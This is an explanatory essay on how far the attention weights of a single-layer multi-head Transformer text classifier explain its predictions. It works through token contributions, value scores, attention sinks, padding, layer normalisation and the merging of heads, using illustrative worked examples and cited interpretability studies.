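# Reading a single-layer multi-head Transformer through its attention heads: how far the weights explain a classification

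## What a single-layer attention classifier computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network architecture for sequences such as text, for machine translation. Variants of it now handle most language tasks, including text classification. Its central operation, attention, builds a vector for one position in a text by taking a weighted average of vectors from all positions. The network computes the weights afresh for every text. An attention head performs this operation, and a Transformer runs several heads side by side. Each head gives every token (a word or part of a word) an attention weight between 0 and 1. A classifier computes these weights whenever it makes a prediction, and many people have read them as the reasons for that prediction.

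Whether that reading holds up depends on what the network does with the weights once it has them, which is hard to trace in a full-size Transformer. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a version small enough to write on one line. It has one layer, several heads and a single output number whose sign gives the class: for a review, above zero means favourable. With notation from *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* by Phuong and Hutter (2022), a mathematical reference on the architecture, the model is

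f(ξ) = (1/K) Σ_i W_ℓ^(i) Σ_t α_t^(i) v_t^(i)

Here ξ is the text, i indexes the K heads and t the positions. The α are the attention weights, the v are vectors that represent the content of the tokens, and W_ℓ is the final layer, which turns vectors into a number.

### From words to vectors

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens ξ_1, …, ξ_T, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. In lecture slides on the same model, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) give rough vocabulary sizes of 100 entries for single characters, 100,000 for whole words, and 30,000 for BERT, a widely used Transformer that splits rarer words into pieces. The computer represents each token only by its index in the vocabulary. In the slides' example, which uses letters as tokens, "DATAIA" becomes 4, 1, 20, 1, 9, 1.

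Arithmetic on such indices would be meaningless, so the network replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of d_e numbers that training adjusts. There is a further problem, which is word order. A weighted average comes out the same however one shuffles its terms, so attention alone cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The network therefore adds a second vector that depends only on the position:

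e_t = (the column of W_e for token ξ_t) + W_p(t)

The embedding matrix W_e has one column per vocabulary entry. The position vector W_p(t) is fixed rather than learned. It consists of sines and cosines of t at different frequencies, which give each position its own pattern. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical translation results.

The model takes input of a fixed length, T_max. It truncates longer texts and fills out shorter ones with a padding token, whose embedding is a single arbitrary vector h plus the usual position vector. The model includes the padded positions in its averaging like any others.

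### Queries, keys and attention weights

From each embedding a head computes three more vectors, by multiplying with three matrices that training has set:

q_t = W_q e_t (the query)

k_t = W_k e_t (the key)

v_t = W_v e_t (the value)

The general form adds a constant vector to each query, key and value, which Lopardo and colleagues set to zero for simplicity. The names suggest a database lookup, in which the query is the search term, the key is the label on an entry and the value is the entry's content.

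The dot product of a query with a key measures how well the two match. For a given query q, the softmax function turns the matches into weights:

α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d_att) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d_att)

where d_att is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. So no token ever gets a negative weight, or a weight of exactly zero. The weights are also relative: a word can gain weight because its own match improved, or because the other words in the text match badly.

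The difference between two words' scaled matches determines the ratio of their weights. If one word has five times the weight of another, its scaled match is higher by ln 5, or about 1.61. With vectors of 64 numbers, √d_att is 8, so its raw dot product is about 12.9 higher.

The division by √d_att is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_att. Vectors with many components therefore tend to produce large dot products. They suspect that these push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small and learning stalls. Lopardo and colleagues note that the learned matrices could in principle absorb the factor, but keep it because it scales the positional part properly.

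### Why only the [CLS] row counts

Every position has a query, so a head can compute an attention matrix whose row s holds the weights for query q_s. But a classifier needs one vector for the whole text. The usual way to get one, as in BERT, is to put an extra token called [CLS] (for "classification") in front of the text and use only the output for its query. The small model does the same, so its prediction uses only the first row of each attention matrix.

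Deleting every row but the first from each head's attention matrix would not change f, because there is no next layer. In a deeper Transformer the other rows matter too, because they produce new vectors for the other positions, which the next layer takes as input. With a window of 256 positions, only 256 of the 65,536 entries in a head's matrix affect the single-layer model's classification.

In a single-layer model, the [CLS] token's query is the same vector for every text once training ends, because the token always has the same embedding and position. A word's match with that query therefore depends only on the word and its position. Its neighbours affect its attention weight only through the total in the softmax denominator, and they do not affect its value vector at all. For example, a sample review in the slides of Lopardo and colleagues contains the phrase "the service is not bad".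 In this model, "bad" has the same value vector there as it would at the same position after "very". The model has no earlier layer that could incorporate "not" into the vector for "bad", as a deeper Transformer can. This limits what it can express but also makes it much easier to audit.

The same slides show a sample [CLS] row for the sentence "ai in paris is great but the weather is bad". The [CLS] token gets 0.11, "ai" 0.19, "bad" 0.17 and "great" 0.16, while "but", "the" and "weather" all round to 0.00. The word "is" occurs twice, with weights of 0.14 and 0.04. Assuming the row comes from the single-layer model, only the position vectors can explain the difference. The eleven printed weights add up to 0.85. Rounding cannot explain a shortfall that large, so the missing 0.15 presumably went to padding.

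### From the weights to a verdict

Each head uses its [CLS] weights to average the value vectors:

ṽ = Σ_t α_t v_t

The K heads do this in parallel on the same embeddings, but each has its own W_q, W_k and W_v, so two heads can weight the same text very differently. According to Vaswani and colleagues, several heads are useful because a single head combines everything into one average, which makes it harder to pick up different kinds of information from different positions. When Lopardo and colleagues plot the matrices of six heads for one short sentence, the heads concentrate on different parts of it.

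The final linear layer has a separate row of weights W_ℓ^(i) for each head. Multiplying this row by the head's average ṽ^(i) gives the head's output, f_i = W_ℓ^(i) ṽ^(i), and f is the mean of these outputs. Since everything after the softmax is linear, applying W_ℓ to each token's value vector before averaging gives the same result. We call s_t = W_ℓ v_t the token's value score in that head.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a classifier with two heads receives a four-word review with the tokens "the", "popular", "questionable" and "menu". "Popular" and "questionable" come from the test sentence in the slides of Lopardo and colleagues, "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trained model, and the example ignores padding and the [CLS] token's own weight.

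| Token | Weight, head 1 | Value score, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Value score, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| popular | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| questionable | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −2 |
| menu | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

Head 1: 0.10 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.30 × (−2) + 0.10 × 1 = −0.40

Head 2: 0.55 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × (−2) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.15

The mean of the two is f = −0.275. That is below zero, so the classifier labels the review negative.

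### The trained model and a standard Transformer layer

Lopardo and colleagues trained their version on film reviews from IMDb, a standard dataset for classifying reviews as positive or negative. They used 20,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing. The window is 256 tokens, so longer reviews are cut off at the end. Embeddings have 128 numbers, and queries, keys and values have 64. They trained for ten passes over the data in batches of 16, using the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0001 and cross-entropy loss. Each head therefore has three 64-by-128 matrices, or 24,576 numbers in total, plus 64 more in the final layer. They describe a single layer's performance on this task as very good but give no accuracy figure.

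A layer of the original Transformer contains more than this. It joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one further matrix, though that step is close to what the small model does, since multiplying a joined-up vector by one matrix amounts to multiplying each head's part by its own block and adding the results. The differences that count lie around the attention:

- A skip connection adds the input of the attention step back to its output.
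- Layer normalisation rescales that sum, by subtracting the mean of the vector's components and dividing by their standard deviation.
- A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It consists of two linear maps with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and it has a skip connection and a normalisation of its own.

In the original design of Vaswani and colleagues, each vector has 512 numbers. Each layer has eight heads of size 64 and a feed-forward network that widens to 2,048 numbers in the middle. The encoder stacks six of these layers.

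Leaving out the skip connection matters very little. Lopardo and colleagues tried adding skip connections and saw no gain in performance, as expected with a single layer. At the [CLS] position, the connection adds the embedding of [CLS], which is the same vector for every review, so with a linear layer after it the output can only shift by a constant. Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward network matters more, because after either of them the output is no longer a weighted average of one score per token. Normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on all the tokens at once, and the feed-forward network applies a ReLU to a sum, which does not in general give the sum of the ReLUs.

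Attention weights are probably about as likely to explain a classification in this small model as in any model, because only the value vectors and one linear layer come between the weights and the output.

### Reading the weights as reasons

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the Transformer, suggest that attention might make networks easier to understand, as a "side benefit" of their design. They report that individual heads clearly learned different tasks, many of them apparently related to the syntax and meaning of the sentence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the field, traces the appeal of this idea to a contrast with earlier recurrent networks, which carry information in an opaque internal state. Attention weights instead form an explicit map from token to token that resembles the way people read. Later studies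 found heads that link a verb to its object, or a pronoun to the person it refers to, which strengthened the impression that attention makes networks easier to understand. According to the review, the underlying assumption that a token with a high weight must matter to the decision was rarely stated explicitly.

A better argument for the weights than their familiarity is that they are "really used by the model", as the slides of Lopardo and colleagues put it. A post-hoc explanation comes from probing a finished model, for example by deleting words and recording how the output changes, and it may miss what happens inside. The attention weights are part of that internal computation. A lecture from the Politecnico di Torino (2026) still reflects this view, presenting attention plots under the title "Attention-based Explainability".

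However, something can be part of the computation without being a correct account of it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can be either one without being the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

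Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their own decisions would improve, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model decides. The paper also rules out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

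On this view, a heat map over the words of a text is a claim about which words mattered, and it needs testing even when it comes from a part of the network regarded as "inherently interpretable". Attention had that reputation until researchers began to dispute it in 2019. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model's decision process and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions.

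That obstacle mostly disappears with the single-layer classifier, because every step from the weights to the classification fits in a small table. In the four-word review, head 1 puts its largest weight on "popular" and head 2 on "the". The plausibility of an explanation is not evidence about the computation, so the fact that most people would point to "questionable" doesn't establish which word explains the −0.275.

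## From an attention weight to a token's contribution

One can split the output of −0.275 for the four-word review exactly into one number per word. The value scores already include the final layer, so it is enough to swap the order of the sums and collect all the terms that belong to one token:

f(ξ) = (1/K) Σ_i Σ_t α_t^(i) s_t^(i) = Σ_t c_t

c_t = (1/K) Σ_i α_t^(i) s_t^(i)

The number c_t is the token's contribution, which is its attention weight times its value score, averaged over the heads. The split involves no approximation and no further run of the model. For the example it gives:

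| Token | Head 1: weight × score | Head 2: weight × score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 × 0 = 0 | 0.55 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| popular | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | +0.10 |
| questionable | 0.30 × (−2) = −0.60 | 0.15 × (−2) = −0.30 | −0.45 |
| menu | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | +0.075 |
| Sum | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.275 |

"Questionable" is the only word that pushes the review towards the negative class. Its contribution is larger than that of the other three words combined, even though it doesn't have the largest attention weight in either head.

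### What the weight leaves out

A softmax weight is always positive, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the predicted class. In head 1, "popular" (0.50) and "questionable" (0.30) both have large weights but move the output in opposite directions. The weight also does not measure how far a word moves the output per unit of weight. "Menu" has a fifth of the weight of "popular" in head 1 but makes the same contribution, because its value score is five times as high.

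In the extreme case, a token's value score is zero. "The" receives more than half of the weight in head 2 but adds nothing to the sum. Lopardo and colleagues note that in a model with one head, the influence of α_t disappears whatever its value if W_ℓ v_t = 0. This can happen even with a large value vector, if it points in a direction that the final layer maps to zero. For example, v = (3, 4) and W_ℓ = (4, −3) give 12 − 12 = 0. The weight on "the" still has an indirect effect, because it leaves less weight for the other words.

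A value score also mixes two things, the word and its place in the text. The embedding is a sum of a word vector and a position vector, so the score is a sum as well:

s_t = W_ℓ W_v (the column of W_e for ξ_t) + W_ℓ W_v W_p(t)

The position term is the same whichever word is at position t. A word unrelated to a review's sentiment can therefore have a non-zero contribution just because of where it occurs.

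The split depends on one convention, the choice of zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method needs a reference point, stated or not. The reference here is an output of zero, which is also the boundary between the two classes. Suppose that every value score were higher by 1 and that the model subtracted 1 at the end. Every text would get the same output as before, because each head's weights sum to 1, but the contribution of "the" would rise from 0 to 0.325 and that of "questionable" would go from −0.45 to −0.225. The small model has no such constant, which makes zero a reasonable reference. If a model has constants in its value vectors or its final layer, whoever computes the split has to choose the reference.

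### Where a head looks and what it writes

A token's attention weight and value score can easily diverge because different matrices produce them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small language models on this separation. The models have at most two layers and contain attention but no feed-forward networks. In each head, the query and key matrices form the query-key (QK) circuit, which sets the attention weights and so determines which tokens the head moves information from. The value and output matrices form the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what information the head moves, and so how a token affects the output once it has received a given weight.

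In the single-layer classifier each circuit shrinks to a single vector per head, because there is only one query that matters and only one output number:

match of token t = u · e_t, with u = W_kᵀ q / √d_att

value score of token t = r · e_t, with r = W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ

Here q is the fixed query of the [CLS] token. Each head in the model that Lopardo and colleagues trained has 24,640 parameters of its own, but after training, its effect on the output for any text depends only on the 128 numbers in u and the 128 in r. Multiplying every word vector by u and by r gives a look-up table with two entries per word. The first is how strongly the word draws attention weight, and the second is the direction and strength of its push on the output. The position vectors give a table of the same kind. The architecture does not tie u to r, so a word like "the" can score high on one and zero on the other.

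The classifier's tables are small enough to sort and read, but language models need much larger ones because they choose among all the words in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues calculate that with about 50,000 tokens, the fully expanded OV circuit of one head has roughly 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer mysterious but is far too large to keep in mind.

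Their thought experiment of freezing the attention patterns shows what a contribution does and doesn't explain. One runs the model once, records every attention weight, then runs it again with those weights held fixed. The output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and in the classifier the contributions are the terms of that function. They account fully for what the value vectors did under the weights that the text produced, but they don't explain why the text produced those weights. The QK circuit determines the weights, so a full account of a word's role must cover both the contributions and that circuit.

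The OV circuit can also reveal behaviour that the attention weights cannot. In one of the one-layer language models, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads mostly copy. When a word receives attention, such a head raises the probability that the same word comes next. They inferred this from the eigenvalues of the OV circuits, which they regard as an imperfect summary, and checked it against the expanded weights. The attention map of a copying head shows which earlier word received attention, but a head that lowered the probability of that word could have the same map.

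Researchers still use this division to study production models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. In a poem, one head at the end of the word "gleam" puts weight on the line break after "dream". The QK circuit matches the vowel sounds of the two line endings, while the OV circuit copies, as it would in a head that repeats exact text. The attention map alone would not suggest rhyme, because it shows only the weight on a line break.

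Another head in the same study shows that a high weight need not mark a close association. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of cases, the country's name put more weight on the foreign city than on any of the country's own. These heads are in a deep model whose earlier layers have reworked the tokens, so the same patterns would not arise in one layer. But the weights of a single-layer head also don't show what its value vectors do.

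### Measuring contributions by vector length

In a deep model, further layers process a head's output vector, so no single row of the final layer turns it into a number. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each token's term instead. They write the head's output as a sum of vectors α f(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output matrices, and take the norm ‖α f(x)‖ as the token's share. This norm is the weight multiplied by ‖f(x)‖, a factor that earlier analyses had ignored.

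They tested the measure on BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The norms ‖f(x)‖ within a head typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average. This spread was moderate but systematic, whereas a random spread of the same size would have left the weights a decent guide. Tokens such as [SEP] (a separator that BERT places after each passage), [CLS], full stops and commas get very large weights, but their vectors f(x) tend to be short. The rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The short vectors offset the large weights, so these tokens added little to the output.

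Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). When Kobayashi and colleagues excluded special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. In BERT, common, uninformative words therefore contribute less mainly because their value vectors are shorter, and a heat map of the weights doesn't show most of this effect.

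Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result about [SEP] by a different method in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They removed the component of BERT's attention weights that cannot affect a head's output, and the peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared.

The norm drops the sign and counts length in every direction, including directions that no later part of the model uses. Both problems are avoidable in the single-layer classifier. The final layer takes the place of the output matrix there, so f(x) is a single number, the value score, and the norm of α f(x) is the size of the contribution without its sign. For head 1 of the example, the norms are 0, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.10. Measuring the length of the value vector before the final layer would be worse, since the vector (3, 4) from earlier has a length of 5 but contributes nothing.

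### Why weight collects on tokens that carry little

Some trained heads give most of their weight to separators, and the usual explanation starts from the softmax. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to the query, so the surplus has to go somewhere. Researchers call a token that collects this surplus an attention sink. In language models it is most often the first token. According to the guide, that token sometimes takes 20% to 50% of a head's weight, even when it only marks the start of the text. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT uses [SEP] as a sink, a "no-op" that lets a head do nothing, and Kobayashi and colleagues read the short vectors of [SEP] as support for that view.

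A sink with a near-zero value vector does have a function. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) starts from that approximation and shows that the weight on the sink acts as a gate. In the classifier, if the sink's value score is zero, one can write the head's output as

f_i = (1 − α_sink) × (the average value score of the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1)

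"The" has this role in head 2. The other three words have a weighted average score of −0.333, which the gate of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 scales to −0.15. The large weight on "the" is therefore informative about the head rather than the word, since it shows that head 2 contributes at 45% of its possible strength on this text.

How sinks arise is less settled. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), which treats attention as a graph, points to the causal mask of language models, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones. In that account, the first token is a natural anchor because every later token can put weight on it, while attention never mixes any other token into it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's first-token sink to three interacting parts: a learned constant in the queries, the effect of the first feed-forward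 network on the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. The paper concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models.

Neither account can apply to the small classifier, which has no causal mask, no constants in its queries and no feed-forward network. The requirement that weights sum to 1 still applies. A sink in this classifier could be the [CLS] token, a frequent word or the padding, and it could differ between heads. *Surgery* (2026), which studies sinks during the fine-tuning of language models, reports that their strength varies widely between heads. It defines the sink as the token that receives the most weight, at any position.

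Giving the surplus weight its own entry in the softmax helps only partly. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of such an entry in a language model, a learnable sink that stands for no token. It absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, and the final design omits the learnable sink.

Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are empty. According to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process both images and text carries structured, global information that shapes the output. If so, deleting sinks from a heat map as noise could remove relevant information. The question is easier in a single-layer classifier, where the [CLS] token has the same value vector for every text and so cannot carry information about a particular one. Its value score in each head is enough to tell whether it is an inert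 sink there. If the score is not zero, the token pushes every review in the same direction, with a strength that varies with its attention weight.

Padding needs the same check. Many implementations mask it out before the softmax, so it gets no weight, but the model Lopardo and colleagues define has no such mask. A review of 40 tokens plus [CLS] leaves 215 of the 256 positions to padding. If all positions matched the query equally well, padding would get 84% of the weight.

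The value vectors at those positions are generally not zero, so the words' contributions add up to f minus the padding's contribution. Suppose padding took half of the weight in each head of the example, with an average value score of +0.6. The contributions of the four words would halve, to a total of −0.1375, and the padding would add +0.30. The output would be +0.1625, and the classifier would label the review positive. A heat map of the words alone would look the same as before once rescaled. Shorter reviews have more padding, so a non-zero padding score can also make the classification depend on length. A table of contributions for this model should have a row for [CLS] and one for the padding.

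### Putting back the rest of the layer

The split is exact because the small model leaves out most of a standard Transformer layer. Adding the missing parts back one at a time shows where the split stops being exact.

A skip connection adds the same constant to the output for every text and leaves each token's contribution unchanged. The contributions still show how the words compare and which way each one pushes the output, but recovering the class also requires the constant, because it can change the output's sign. For example, a constant of +0.30 would turn an output of −0.275 into +0.025.

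In a deep model the added term can be much larger than the rest. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions rather than from the position itself. In BERT-base the share was on average 97.1% by the attention weights alone and 85.2% by the norms ‖α f(x)‖. It fell to 22.3% when they included the skip connection and to 18.8% when they also included layer normalisation. Attention maps that ignore the skip connection therefore greatly overstate how much BERT mixes words in any one layer.

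In the single-layer classifier, every difference between two reviews has to pass through the attention weights and value vectors, however large the constant is, so these figures aren't a reason to discount its attention.

Layer normalisation looks more damaging, because its divisor depends on all the tokens. But Kobayashi and colleagues show that an exact split survives. If the vector y that enters the normalisation is a sum of parts y_j, then

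LN(y) = Σ_j (y_j − m(y_j)) / σ(y) ⊙ γ + β

where m is the mean of a vector's components, σ(y) is the standard deviation of the whole vector's components, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each part can have its own mean subtracted. All the parts share the divisor σ(y). The subtraction and γ are fixed linear operations, which one can fold into the final layer and so into the value scores.

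The remaining step divides all the contributions in a text by the same number, σ(y). If the adjusted contributions were those of the example and σ(y) were 0.5, they would all double, to 0, +0.20, −0.90 and +0.15. Their signs and relative sizes within the review would stay the same. Comparisons between reviews are unreliable unless one also reports σ(y), because the same word with the same weight contributes more in a text where σ(y) is smaller. A token whose value score s is zero can still change σ(y), and therefore the size of every other contribution. If β or the skip connection adds a constant term, this rescaling can even change the predicted class.

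Exact additivity ends at the feed-forward network. Suppose one of its hidden units receives the example's four contributions as input and applies a ReLU. The total is −0.275, so the unit outputs 0. Applying the ReLU to each word separately gives 0, 0.10, 0 and 0.075, which add up to 0.175. Each word no longer has a unique share, because its effect depends on whether the others have switched the unit on.

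In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) use integrated gradients to restore a split. This method follows the output along a straight line from a baseline input, here zero, to the actual input, and credits each part with the change it causes along the way. For a single hidden unit with total input S and an activation function g where g(0) = 0, each part x_j gets x_j × g(S)/S. With a ReLU, each part passes through unchanged if S is positive and gets zero if S is negative.

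The shares add up to the unit's output, a property known as completeness, but other shares can also be complete relative to a baseline. In the example all four words get zero, even "questionable", which keeps the unit off. If the baseline is the same input with the −0.45 set to zero, the unit's output goes from 0.175 to 0, and integrated gradients assign the whole change of −0.175 to "questionable". Both sets of shares are complete for their baselines, but they measure different things, and the model's arithmetic doesn't favour either. Sarpong and Commey make this point about references in general.

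How much this matters depends on how far the feed-forward network rearranges the shares. Kobayashi and colleagues compared maps of token influence before and after the network, and scored the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. Averaged over layers, the change was 0.21 for BERT-base and 0.15 for GPT-2. Layer normalisation changed the maps more, by 0.27 and 0.38 respectively. They also found that the skip connection and normalisation around the network partly cancel its effect. So the feed-forward network mostly preserves the ranking of tokens in these models, at least when measured from a zero baseline, though the change was much larger than average in some layers of BERT. The contributions remain exact up to the input of each hidden unit.

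## Combining several heads into one explanation

The four-word review has eight attention weights, four from each head, but a heat map has room for only one number per word. Anyone who wants such a map has to merge the heads first. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two most common ways are to average a token's weights over the heads and to take the largest of them:

α-avg_t = (1/K) Σ_i α_t^(i)

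α-max_t = max_i α_t^(i)

For the example this gives:

| Token | Average weight | Maximum weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0 |
| popular | 0.375 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| questionable | 0.225 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| menu | 0.075 | 0.10 | +0.075 |

Averaging the attention weights over the heads ranks "popular" first, while taking their maximum ranks "the" first. The contributions, which multiply each weight by its value score before averaging over the heads, rank "questionable" first. Both heat maps would rank that word third out of four.

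The maximum takes each token's score from a single head, so one head that uses a token as a sink can push that token to the top of the map. The score of 0.55 for "The" comes from head 2 alone. The average reduces the influence of such a head. If one head out of six gave a full stop a weight of 0.90 and the other five gave it 0.02 each, the maximum would be 0.90 but the average only about 0.17. The averages also still sum to 1, whereas the maxima in the example sum to 1.45 and so can't be read as shares.

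Lopardo and colleagues show a similar disagreement in a trained model. For a sentence containing the words "popular" and "questionable", they compared both attention maps, the average and the maximum, with five post-hoc explanations. One was LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a linear model to the outputs. The other four used gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in a token's embedding. Both attention maps ranked "popular" first, but none of the other five methods did. All seven gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as negative. In this one example, the disagreement is between attention and the other methods, but Lopardo and colleagues add that the average and the maximum can in general lead to very different explanations.

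Averaging is the right way to merge the heads in one case. If a token has the same value score s in every head, its contribution is exactly s times its average weight. This holds for "questionable", where 0.225 × (−2) = −0.45. When the value scores differ between heads, the contribution has a second term:

c_t = ᾱ_t s̄_t + (1/K) Σ_i (α_t^(i) − ᾱ_t)(s_t^(i) − s̄_t)

The bars stand for averages over the heads. The second term is a covariance, which is positive if the heads that give the token more weight also have higher value scores for it. For "popular", the covariance is only −0.0125, which lowers the contribution from 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.1125 to 0.10. The covariance can also make up a token's whole contribution.

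### Heads that cancel

Suppose that another review contains the word "cheap" and that both heads give it a weight of 0.60. Its value score is +1.5 in head 1 and −1.5 in head 2. Its contribution is then

(0.60 × 1.5 + 0.60 × (−1.5)) / 2 = 0

The word "cheap" moves each head's output by 0.90, more than any word does in the first review, but the two effects cancel. The average and the maximum are both 0.60, so a heat map would show "cheap" as the main reason for a classification to which it contributed nothing.

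The average and maximum maps also fail to show the direction of a word's effect when the heads cancel only partly. With weights of 0.80 in head 1 and 0.40 in head 2, "cheap" contributes +0.30. With the two weights exchanged, it contributes −0.30. In both cases the average weight is 0.60 and the maximum is 0.80. If the rest of the review contributed +0.10, the output would be +0.40 in the first case and −0.20 in the second, so the predicted class would change. Other words in the review can shift the weights in this way, because they share each head's total weight with "cheap" and may match the query better in one head than in the other.

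The training loss does not rule out heads that cancel each other, since it depends only on the mean of their outputs. There is some evidence of opposed heads in language models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method for inferring which relations a head implements from its parameters, for example between a word and its translation. Some heads implement a "suppressive variant" of a relation, which works against the same output. In Llama 3.1 models, heads in the same group often implemented the same relations or their suppressive variants. This doesn't show that such heads cancel on the same token in the same text, or how often a small classifier learns them. Listing each head's share separately, here +0.45 and −0.45, reveals any cancellation.

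### Naming a head from a few texts

Keeping the heads apart raises a different problem, that of describing what each one does. This is difficult because attention weights depend on the input and a head can have several functions. Someone might look at a head's weights on some sample texts and call it, say, the head for negative adjectives. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual version of this procedure, in which researchers choose a task or a set of inputs, find the heads that matter for it and name them accordingly.

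Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to check such names against a broad range of text. The tool displays a head's attention weights on many documents and plots its query, key and output vectors so a user can see whether they form separate groups. It can also break down a single attention weight into the features of the two positions that produced it.

One of the heads Luger and colleagues examined is in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied only one of its jobs. At a line break, it puts weight on the previous line break, which helps the model compute the width of the line. On a wider range of text, Luger and colleagues found two more jobs. The model's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". From "776", the head puts weight on "1". It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's vectors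 for the three jobs formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a hint rather than a test, but they also found few examples outside the three jobs.

Even with the heads' jobs identified, the weights did not fully show what the heads did. On sample texts, the year head seemed to respond to every year from 1000 to 1999, and the features behind individual weights suggested the same. Luger and colleagues then put one year after another into a fixed prompt and found that the head gave strong weight only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed this limit.

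A head's name can also be too narrow. Another head in the same model was known for picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues now think it more generally helps the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text. Their best guess is that this is one function rather than several, though they say they aren't fully convinced and don't have a description precise enough to test.

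Many attention heads in language models appear to do several jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most strongly associated with each head of GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate is rough because the method can miss a more abstract common theme. The researchers also tested one head on two synthetic datasets, one for each of its supposed tasks. On both datasets, removing that head raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) described a head that promotes the next item in a sequence but also completes acronyms and copies earlier words. In translation models, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found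 a few "general-purpose" heads that serve several languages and grammatical phenomena.

All of these heads are in deep models, and some of what makes them hard to read doesn't occur in a single layer. In one text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the position of "a", so the word itself was irrelevant. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. In the single-layer classifier, the vector at "a" contains only the word "a" and its position. The classifier also uses only the [CLS] query, so none of its heads could connect "776" to "1" as a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does.

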